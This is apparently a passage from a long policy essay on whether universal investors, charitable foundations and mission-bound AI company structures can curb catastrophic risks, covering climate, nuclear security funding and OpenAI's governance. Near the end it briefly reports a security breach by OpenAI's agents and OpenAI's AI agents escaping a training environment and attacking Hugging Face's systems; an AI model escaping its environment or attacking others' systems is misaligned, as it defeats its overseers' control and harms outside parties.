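In *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, Quigley (2019) applies the idea to catastrophic risk, stressing "fat-tail" events, which are extreme outcomes that are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest. Suppose a danger has a 95 per cent chance of costing a fund 2 per cent of its value and a 5 per cent chance of costing it 60 per cent. The expected loss is 4.9 per cent, and the unlikely disaster accounts for most of it. A fund that planned only for the most likely outcome would spend far too little on prevention. It also could not protect itself by diversifying, since the disaster would damage nearly every company at once.

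Most funds hire outside firms to manage at least some of their money. Quigley calls the largest of these firms, which mainly track indexes, "universal managers" and argues that asset managers' incentives discourage action on catastrophic risks. These funds therefore finance conduct that harms their long-term interests. The three biggest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were together the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies, according to ProMarket (2022).

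Fees help explain the conflict. A manager that charges 0.05 per cent a year and adds $50 million to a client's portfolio by campaigning for change at companies earns an extra $25,000 a year. The manager pays for the campaign, while rivals that track the same index get the same return without paying. Owners can respond by changing managers. In 2025 Britain's People's Pension moved £28 billion away from State Street, and the Dutch fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock, both partly because of how the managers used their influence on companies.

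### Would BlackRock's funds gain if Exxon shrank?

Condon (2021) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that diversified investors press oil companies to cut emissions in order to protect the rest of their portfolios. She is unconvinced by the investors' usual explanation that they are protecting the oil company's own value. Index funds, which cannot sell a company while it stays in the index, have been among the most vocal in demanding climate disclosure. Shareholders with more concentrated holdings appear to support climate proposals less.

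In Condon's example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 per cent, and their share prices fall by 20 per cent, which costs BlackRock $6.3 billion. She then uses a standard model of the climate and economy to estimate the benefit of removing 1 per cent of the world's industrial emissions every year until 2100. Even discounted at 7 per cent, the avoided damage is worth $9.7 billion to BlackRock's portfolio, more than it loses on the two companies.

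It would stop being profitable if other producers replaced more than about 35 per cent of the lost emissions, and Condon calls the example an oversimplification. BlackRock would also keep little of the gain, because the money belongs to its clients. A gain for the portfolio need not be a gain for society either. *Deconstructing Shareholder Climate Activism* (Mormann, 2021) quotes Condon's suspicion that common owners' behaviour does not match the welfare of society as a whole.

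### Can investors get what they want?

In *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, a London Business School paper, Gosling (2024) sets two tests for this kind of pressure. First, there must be a credible, evidence-based path from the goal to better portfolio returns, after allowing for risk. Second, investors must have the tools to achieve the goal without exposing their clients to excessive costs. He applies both tests to the popular goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

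The financial case is strong for avoiding extreme warming and weaker for the 1.5°C goal. In the studies that Gosling reviews, holding warming below 2°C rather than 3°C raises world GDP in 2100 by 2 to 13 per cent. Limiting it to 1.5°C typically adds about another 2 per cent. Share prices may respond differently from GDP. In a 2019 analysis, the managers of Norway's fund estimated that the shift away from fossil fuels would cost the portfolio 1 per cent in a 3°C scenario, 4 per cent at 2°C and 8 per cent at 1.5°C. They estimated that physical damage from roughly 4°C of warming would cost it only 4 per cent.

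A fund that trusted those figures would have a financial reason to prefer a hotter world. Gosling agrees with a group of actuaries and scientists who call such estimates complacent. Norway's fund now says that a delayed policy response would cost it more than staying on a 2°C path.

Investors' ability to achieve the 1.5°C goal is more doubtful. One study that Gosling cites found that 10 per cent of investors' climate requests to companies succeeded, as did nearly half of the environmental and social requests that investors made jointly. Many of the successes involved cheap steps such as publishing data. Company directors generally owe their duties to their own company, so they cannot sacrifice its long-term profits to help their shareholders' other holdings. Selling shares also has little effect. Gosling estimates that even a large rise in a polluter's cost of raising money would hurt it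 only as much as losing about a quarter of its profits, while a carbon tax of $100 a tonne would wipe out the profits of over half the companies in heavily polluting industries.

Many polluters are also controlled by insiders, often governments, who can ignore an index fund. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, examined the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders own more than a fifth of the shares make up 94 per cent of the group's value.

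Gosling still recommends that funds make realistic requests to companies, support better climate policy, and make small investments, perhaps up to 5 per cent of the portfolio, that credibly reduce climate risk.

### What large funds have done

Investors have sometimes forced a company to change. In 2021 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all backed candidates from the small fund Engine No. 1, which won three seats on Exxon's board. But Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was endangering its own future profits, so the vote does not show that the three asset managers would accept lower profits at Exxon to benefit the rest of the market.

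Their support for environmental and social proposals has since collapsed. BlackRock backed 47 per cent of them in the year to June 2021 and about 4 per cent (20 of 493) in the year to June 2024. Vanguard backed none of the 400 it considered in the 2024 American season. BlackRock said many proposals had become too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did, so the fall partly reflects a change in what shareholders proposed.

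Political pressure made joint action harder too. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the three managers, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. BlackRock left a large net-zero alliance of asset managers in January 2025, and the alliance suspended its work days later. In *Universal ownership*, Docherty (2024) discusses what he calls a hostile environment for corporate engagement. He argues that engagement alone cannot decarbonise markets, and urges funds to work with governments and oppose lobbying against climate policy.

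Asset managers also face conflicts among their clients. Tallarita looked at the twenty index funds of the three managers with the largest holdings in Exxon. Under plausible assumptions, many of them would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the stock market as a whole. Condon points out that a pension fund that pays all its members from one pool avoids this problem. In 2023 Norway's fund supported proposals for emissions targets at Exxon and Chevron, but each received about a tenth of the votes.

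### What a portfolio leaves out

Universal owners own only part of the economy. Listed companies produce only about a quarter of American GDP, and index funds own little in most poor countries. Tallarita traced where the companies held by BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds earn their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 per cent of the world's people but provide 8 per cent of that revenue. A drought that ruined millions of small farmers in those regions might barely affect the funds.

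Covid-19 showed how far share prices can diverge from people's welfare. American shares fell by a third in early 2020, then returned to a record high that August. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Pension funds have a further reason to give too little weight to such losses, since a pensioner's death usually reduces what the fund owes. *Universal Ownership and the Polycrisis* (Quigley, 2023) treats the pandemic as evidence of risks that universal owners should counter, but the market's recovery suggests that their financial reason to do so can be much weaker than society's reason.

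These investors give even less weight to future people. Tallarita considers what a fund owning 1 per cent of the world economy would have paid in 2023 for a $1 trillion benefit to the market in 2150. The values for the whole market follow from his figures for the fund.

| | Discounted at 2 per cent | Discounted at 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the whole market | $81 billion | $185 million |
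| Value to the fund | $809 million | Less than $2 million |

Patience multiplies the fund's figure by more than 400, but the result is still a hundredth of the market's. Distant obligations do not make a fund patient in this sense. A fund that must pay pensions in 2070 may still reject a project returning 2 per cent a year if it expects 7 per cent from shares.

Discounting also removes from investors' calculations some of the catastrophes that matter most to later generations. Once the Greenland ice sheet passes a certain point, its melting could commit the world to about seven metres of sea-level rise, but the rise would take at least a thousand years. Gosling thinks that a fund with a purely financial duty can consider only tipping points that are close, fast and severe enough to affect its returns.

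### When the danger makes up much of the index

In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of universal ownership to other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and advanced AI. They argue that it is self-defeating for investors with a stake in the whole economy to let their companies contribute to these risks.

The argument is partly right for a single AI company. The $1 trillion company in the earlier worked example would accept up to a 9 per cent risk of extinction to gain $100 billion. A fund that owned an equal slice of every listed company would be far more cautious. If the world's listed shares are worth $150 trillion, it would accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,500. But people valuing their own lives would accept only about 1 in 800,000.

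The fund would accept more extinction risk the more AI raised its total value. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500. If a risky launch raised the value of all seven by 10 per cent, a fund tracking that index would gain about 3 per cent, so it would accept an extinction risk of up to about 3 per cent. If AI raised share prices everywhere by 20 per cent, the fund would accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent. Some of that rise might come from paying workers less, which the fund would count as a gain even though the workers lost as much.

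Owning all the competitors could still make AI safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams take full precautions if they do not care which team wins, and an investor with equal stakes in every team has no financial reason to care. But such an investor may be unable to slow the race, because the founders of Meta and Alphabet control most of the votes at their companies and other developers may have no listed shares to buy. Regulators also have good reason to worry when one investor discourages rivals from competing.

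Excluding AI companies would be costly for a fund that is supposed to follow the market. According to Kemp and colleagues, Norway's fund has excluded 16 companies on humanitarian grounds for helping to produce nuclear weapons. In 2025, however, Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, after ministers warned that the fund might have to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies. The ethical concern was those companies' work for Israel, but the fund would face the same difficulty if it objected to their AI.

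### Should asset owners act together on existential risk?

In *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Project Syndicate), Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, proposes that large asset owners jointly treat existential risk as a binding concern. He thinks that governments are too divided to govern AI and that competitive pressure prevents companies from regulating themselves. Sovereign funds, public pension funds and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion, and in his view a disaster anywhere threatens them all.

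Nepal News (2026), which reprinted the article in full, gives the details of the plan:

- Members would agree on measures to track, such as independent safety audits and human oversight of AI in critical decisions.
- Every asset manager handling their money would have to report on these.
- A new non-profit would combine the data anonymously and publish benchmarks, and members would disclose how their own exposure compared.
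- Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent audits and follow risk-management rules to receive members' capital.

Friedman's precedents include the Sullivan Principles of 1977, which investors used to press American companies over their treatment of workers in apartheid South Africa. Their record is mixed, because Leon Sullivan abandoned them ten years later and called for companies to leave the country. Another precedent is the non-profit that American insurers created in 1971 to pool data on losses, but those insurers had actual losses to draw on, which investors don't have for an unprecedented catastrophe.

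Friedman also overstates how much the funds own. He says they own a majority share of the world economy, apparently because $75 trillion is about 70 per cent of world GDP. But GDP measures one year's output, and the world's total wealth is several times larger. Most share trading passes money between investors without giving any to the company, so members would have the most influence when an AI company needed to sell new shares or borrow.

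He sees no antitrust risk, because members would share data through a neutral body rather than coordinate their investments. That argument works better for the benchmarks than for the audit requirement, because competing investors who jointly refused money to companies that failed an audit could face accusations like those in the coal lawsuit.

The plan may also depend more on governments than Friedman suggests. Sovereign funds belong to states, and some of those states want to lead in AI. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, put money into OpenAI in 2024. A state that hopes to gain power from AI may not let its fund withhold capital for the world's safety, even if doing so would benefit the fund's own portfolio.

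## Can foundations speak for society and for future people?

A charitable foundation has no shareholders or pensioners to pay, so it can spend money on people who will never repay it, including people not yet born. Pension funds, by contrast, have no financial reason to prevent losses that never reach their portfolios. A foundation's main interest is its mission, which its donors and trustees choose. "Society" here means all present and future people, except in the political theorist Rob Reich's argument, where it means the citizens of one democracy.

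### Free from voters and customers

Reich thinks this freedom is a problem for democracy. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he points out that customers can put a company out of business and voters can remove a government, but people who dislike a foundation's grants can do nothing about them. Grantees have a reason not to complain, because they usually want another grant. American law requires a foundation to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year and file a basic tax form, and it lets the founder fix the foundation's purpose forever.

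Taxpayers cover part of the cost of charitable giving. In Reich's example, a rich donor who gave $1,000 to a food bank in 2017 saved $390 in tax. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) put the subsidy at up to 73 cents of each dollar the wealthiest Americans give. They work for a campaigning think tank that itself receives foundation money.

Reich also thinks the best argument for foundations is their lack of accountability. Companies need profits to survive, and politicians need results before the next election, so neither has much reason to pay for a long experiment that may fail. A foundation can fund such experiments and hand over whatever works. Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed to them, usually 10 per cent a year, and the towns took over when his grants stopped.

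Nuclear security offers a similar case. As the Soviet Union broke up, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings drew up the first plan for dealing with its loose nuclear weapons, and foundations paid for much of this kind of work, according to Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. Congress began funding such a programme in 1991, and it helped deactivate thousands of warheads. Krepon co-founded a research centre that relied on foundation grants, so he is not a neutral judge.

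Reich's argument works best when people can see a programme's results, such as the number of visitors to a town library, and a government is willing to take the programme over. Nobody can count the pandemics that a grant prevented, and there is no world government to adopt a programme that protects everyone.

Reich doubts that most foundations take the risks that would justify their privileges. He would set a minimum size of perhaps $10 million or $50 million, so that each could afford expert staff, and a maximum life of about 100 years. He also suggests that outside experts review their long-term strategies. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues that foundations face informal pressures much as federal judges do. Another reply there, *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, accepts that foundations' experiments may offset some, but not all, of the harm their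 concentrated power does to democracy.

Giving voters more control over a foundation would not necessarily help future people or foreigners, who cannot vote in its country. It could even narrow the foundation's concerns to those of that country's present citizens. But a foundation that claims to act for future people has no mandate from them either, and they cannot correct it if it misjudges what they need.

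### Should a foundation save its money for later?

The economist Philip Trammell argues that a donor who cares equally about people in all periods should often invest money now and give it away much later. Most people and governments are impatient, so savers earn a return for waiting, which a patient donor doesn't mind doing. Other donors will also fund many of today's projects, so the patient donor can save for needs those donors neglect.

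Let r be the yearly return on the fund after inflation, g the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same amount of good, and h the yearly chance that the fund is lost or abandons its purpose. Waiting t years multiplies the good that a donor can expect to do by

[(1 + r)(1 − h) / (1 + g)]^t

The table assumes a return of 5 per cent, costs that rise by 2 per cent a year, and a wait of 100 years.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund or its purpose | Expected good compared with spending now |
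|---|---|
| None | 18 times as much |
| 1 per cent | 6.6 times |
| 2 per cent | 2.4 times |
| 3 per cent | 0.9 times |

In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen and spend in stages over 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held about $5 million and $2 million. But the apprenticeships Franklin had in mind had largely disappeared, so the managers had to find other borrowers.

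A fund's values can change as well. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that it showed too little regard for the capitalism that had paid for it. Such drift goes against the founder's wishes but may benefit society, since later trustees can drop a founder's prejudices. Strict rules against drift would preserve mistakes along with good intentions. Reich agrees with the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought it absurd to let anyone fix the use of money forever.

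An ordinary American foundation could not follow Trammell's plan in this example, because the 5 per cent it must pay out each year would use up its whole return. Donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts, have no minimum payout. Reich criticises them because donors get their tax relief immediately while charities may wait years for the money.

Waiting to spend makes less sense when the danger is extinction, since a fund cannot help anyone afterwards. Trammell accepts that a patient donor should spend heavily if the present offers unusually good opportunities. Donors with a long horizon can therefore have reason to spend now, and those who agree about the value of future people can still disagree about when to spend.

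### Why MacArthur left nuclear security

A foundation can abandon a cause long before its money runs out. The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on international security in 1984. Between 2014 and 2020 it gave about $15 million a year for nuclear work, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). That was about a third of the $47 million a year that private donors gave to the field, though MacArthur estimated its share at about 45 per cent. In February 2021 it announced that it would leave the field.

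MacArthur ran its nuclear work as a "Big Bet", a programme with a fixed end date. It aimed to stop the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025 (Persbo and Seyle, 2025, *Reclaiming Relevance*). Writing on MacArthur's behalf in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explain that they saw no "line of sight" to the programme's goals in time. MacArthur also had a new president and had lost its lead nuclear officer, so it may have had no senior person willing to defend the work. It has not given those changes as reasons for ending the work.

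Missing a target gave MacArthur a good reason to choose a different one, but it was not evidence that nuclear war had become less likely or that the foundation's other nuclear grants had failed. A foundation that demands a clear route to success within a few years will also tend to neglect prevention, because no grantee can point to the war it stopped. MacArthur could legally exist forever, but in this case it acted on a shorter time horizon than the danger required.

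The MacArthur Foundation softened its exit from the nuclear field with about $30 million in final grants. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people, including grantees and other funders. Nearly half of the ten organisations funded as anchors of the field found some replacement funding, but most still worried about keeping their work going. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave. MacArthur was closing other Big Bets too, but in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, grantees said the nuclear field had suffered most because its base of support was so small.

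Toma had expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give about $10 million. Much of that was to come from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023. One foundation's change of strategy and one company's bankruptcy had removed much of the money the field was counting on, while Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons.

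### Has anyone replaced the money?

The Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear security. In 2025 it formed a group of donors with up to $10.2 million to spend (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Over the two years first planned, that is up to $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give annually.

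Nearly 500 projects applied for the consortium's first round of grants, and 12 received a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). One of the 12 models the effects of nuclear war, a subject on which the National Academies had found large gaps in the evidence. Carnegie has also announced 20 nuclear grants of $300,000 to $800,000 each, eight of them through the consortium.

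Having more donors offers some protection, but not if they all leave for the same reasons. Persbo and Seyle, whose organisation belongs to the Carnegie group, cite a count showing that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. As the Cold War ended, some donors thought arms control had stalled, and attention moved to civil wars and terrorism.

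A dominant donor can also discourage others, much as Big Atlantis discouraged Little Atlantis in Olson and Zeckhauser's example of an alliance. While MacArthur paid, a smaller foundation could reasonably decide that its money would do more good elsewhere. If MacArthur's exit made each remaining dollar more valuable, other donors should have come in. But they needed time to hire staff and learn the subject, and experts who had lost their jobs could not wait that long.

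Governments are a poor substitute for foundations in funding some of this work. Government money in this field goes mainly to national security, so a government may not want to fund people who question its arsenal or estimate how many foreigners would starve in a nuclear war. Toma compares the field's few tens of millions of dollars with the $63.4 billion a year that the United States spends on its nuclear forces.

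### One donor and a whole field

Research on existential risk also relies on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for its grants.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training of researchers | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
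| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026, about 65 times what the nuclear group awarded in its first round. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. If the couple changed their minds, AI safety could lose far more than nuclear security lost when MacArthur left.

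The contrast between the two fields shows how much a few donors' preferences matter. A funder may have good reasons to favour AI and biosecurity, especially if it expects those risks to be larger or easier to reduce. But no donor of similar size disagrees and funds nuclear security instead.

### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field relies too much on the values of a small and powerful group. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

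- Transhumanism values new forms of life that technology could make possible, such as people with far longer lives or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is sometimes the one with the best effects on the distant future, even at the expense of people alive today.

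Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief can be right, but they object to letting it guide decisions that affect everyone.

These beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technological progress could qualify. Many people would be content with that future. A field that treats it as a disaster may favour dangerous technologies that promise to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp therefore propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which future is best, and giving a wider range of people a say in which risks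 to accept.

An earlier version by Cremer and Kemp (2021) lists some of the donors. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp worked. Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, and $196 million for work on risks from AI. Several donors also hold advisory posts.

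These links give donors a way to influence the research, but they do not prove that donors changed its conclusions. Bostrom published his main ideas before most of this money arrived, so donors may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them. That could still make the field one-sided, because researchers with other views would find it harder to get jobs. Two critics, each at a different donor-funded institute, were able to publish the paper, so some dissent was possible.

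### Can AI investors pay for AI safety?

Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach make a sharper accusation in *Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse* (2022), published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Corporation. They imagine a billionaire whose technology harms people now and might one day destroy humanity. By paying thinkers to discuss the distant danger, the billionaire could draw attention away from the present harm and so delay regulation. Kaspersen and Wallach see this strategy in AI, where some billionaires fund both the technology and the institutes that study its existential risks. They do not doubt the philosophers' good intentions.

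Their further claim that research on present harms is much harder to fund, if not impossible, is too strong. In 2023 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, committed more than $200 million to making AI serve the public, including work on its present harms.

The conflict of interest is real, however. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. Chen suspects that both still have much of their wealth in AI (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). Coefficient Giving has promised a malaria charity future shares from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Giving away the gains removes a private motive, but the funder still has a reason to want those investments to rise in value, because they would then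 pay for more bed nets.

Suppose a foundation holds $8 billion of AI shares and could pay for a campaign that would lead to stricter safety rules. If the rules lowered the value of the shares by 10 per cent, the foundation would have $800 million less to give away. It should still pay for the campaign if the rules would do more good than $800 million of grants. But its trustees would be judging a cut to their own budget, and grantees who favour strict rules may hesitate to say so because the foundation pays their salaries.

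Defenders reply that little of this work would exist without these donors. Governments spent little on AI safety when Open Philanthropy began funding it, and companies had reason to avoid research that might delay their products. Donors have also paid for work that could hurt AI investors. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

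That example is weaker than it looks, because an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI could benefit anyone who owned shares in Anthropic. A better example is Tallinn, who in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The pause would have restricted companies he had invested in. Warnings about extinction have also led to demands for much stricter rules than most present harms would justify, so they would be a poor way to avoid regulation.

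### When AI companies supply the money

AI fortunes will probably provide a growing share of this funding. The journalist Bradley Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan estimates that the next wave of funding will be $40 billion a year, although this depends on the two listings. Even a small part of that would far exceed what foundations spend on nuclear risk.

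Such money would rise and fall with the AI industry. Chen asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted would have guessed the chance was above 10 per cent. After such a fall, a foundation that had $10 billion, including $8 billion in AI shares, would have $3.6 billion left.

For AI safety this might matter less than it seems, because a crash could also slow the technology down. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that safety funding would be much less useful in that case. A boom would bring in money just as the danger grew. But if foundations paid for work on pandemics and nuclear war with AI shares, a crash would cut their budgets without reducing those threats. Selling some of the shares early would reduce that risk, and would also make it easier for a foundation to support rules that AI companies disliked.

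### What Danish foundations do with companies

In Denmark, foundations have controlled large companies for generations, much as the OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker. Such a foundation has no owners, and its charter typically requires it to look after the company and give some of the profits to good causes.

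Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundations kept their shares longer than other owners did. Their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. In an earlier study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as others.

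Those comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of foundation ownership from the kind of company that founders leave to a foundation, because founders may be more likely to create one for a business that is already stable. Managers might also change rarely because nobody has enough power to dismiss a bad one. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann studied 113 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that they performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management, perhaps because the board could judge the company more like an outside owner.

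The studies give good reason to think that foundation ownership can lead a company to plan further ahead without ruining its profits, but they do not measure whether the company does less harm to outsiders. A brewer that plans decades ahead still has no financial reason to consider the harm alcohol does to drinkers' families, and it may have more reason than a brewer focused on the short term to resist taxes that would reduce sales for decades.

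The foundation's charitable work can even strengthen its interest in high profits, because dividends pay for its grants. Novo Nordisk's profits have helped make its foundation one of the richest in the world and a major funder of medical research. Some of those profits came from American patients, who faced high insulin prices for years. The company cut the list prices of some of its insulins by up to 75 per cent in 2024, after long political pressure.

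## Can an AI company bind itself to humanity's interests?

Control by a foundation seems to make Danish companies plan further ahead, but there is no evidence that it makes them take into account the harm they do to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something more ambitious by writing the good of humanity into their legal documents and creating bodies that can put it ahead of profit. How well this binds them depends on what they do when the mission costs money, and on who can take them to court if they neglect it. Except where a government speaks for its own country, "society" here means all present and future people, because both companies promise to serve them.

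### Who can enforce a mission?

AI companies have used four legal tools, often in combination. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose, so a nonprofit that controls a company can appoint company directors who put that purpose first. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Special share classes separate voting rights from financial stakes, so someone can control a company without owning most of it. A purpose trust can hold such shares, and its trustees serve a goal instead of named beneficiaries.

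| Tool | Who can enforce the mission | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Control by a nonprofit | A state attorney general | The nonprofit and its directors |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The company's directors |
| Special share class | Whoever holds the shares | The company, if it ignores their votes |
| Purpose trust, as Anthropic designed it | The company and large, long-term shareholders | The trustees |

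Only the attorney general, who answers to the voters of one state, acts for the public. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in its public purpose. A victim could sue over an injury, as with any company, but not over the company's failure to benefit humanity as it promised.

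Shareholders can sue over the promise if together they own 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million. At the $83 that Anthropic charged when it went public, that is about 24,000 shares, so a small campaigning fund could bring a case. It would probably lose, because Delaware judges accept how directors strike the balance if the directors were well informed, had no personal stake and made a decision that a sensible person could have approved. Directors who released a risky model could reply that the revenue pays for safety research.

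A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI became one a month after its creation in March 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, reports that it went back to being an ordinary company about a year later.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit could not control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment while the nonprofit kept control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

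The cap mattered only if AI became extraordinarily profitable. If investors put in $1 billion and the company eventually paid out $500 billion, investors would receive $100 billion and the nonprofit $400 billion. Investors had no reason to accept extra danger for profits above the cap, but until returns reached it, they had as much reason to hurry as any other investor.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned within a week, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

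OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and no court overruled it. It backed down because employees could take most of the company's value elsewhere. Many of them also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce staff and large technology companies. A structure that protects the mission only from ordinary shareholders therefore doesn't protect it from some of the people most able to defeat it. However, money may not have been the staff's main motive, because the board gave them little explanation for its decision.

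### The bargain of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the company. The nonprofit's chairman dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26 per cent stake. The restructuring also reportedly removed the caps on investors' returns (Weiss 2026).

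In the earlier example, the Foundation would now receive $130 billion of a $500 billion payout instead of $400 billion. If the payout were only $50 billion, it would receive $13 billion instead of nothing. The old and new arrangements give it the same amount when the payout is about $135 billion. The real caps varied between investors, but the Foundation gains from the change in moderate outcomes and gives up a great deal in those where AI captures much of the world's income.

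The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company comes from a separate Class N share. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) explain that this share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The Foundation could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and keep that power. Bracy and Aguilar present this as a danger to investors, but it could be an advantage for society. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a delay that lowered its value by 10 per cent would cost the Foundation $26 billion if it still held the stake, and nothing if it had sold it.

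The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring, and they used that power to negotiate its terms. The agreed terms let a committee of the Foundation stop the release of a model. They also require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, whereas directors would usually have to balance the mission against profit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the main concessions as proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI will stay in California. The commitment to stay serves Californians, who elect the attorney general, but doesn't benefit humanity as a whole.

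Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company, so most of the people who are supposed to check the company's decisions also make them. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. The Foundation had a year to add a second director who wasn't on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

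### The critics' verdict after one year

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the restructuring published on its first anniversary, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but argues that it failed their intent. It makes two further complaints:

- OpenAI dropped the reference to safety from its mission statement and has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. It closed the latest, its Preparedness team, shortly before its AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
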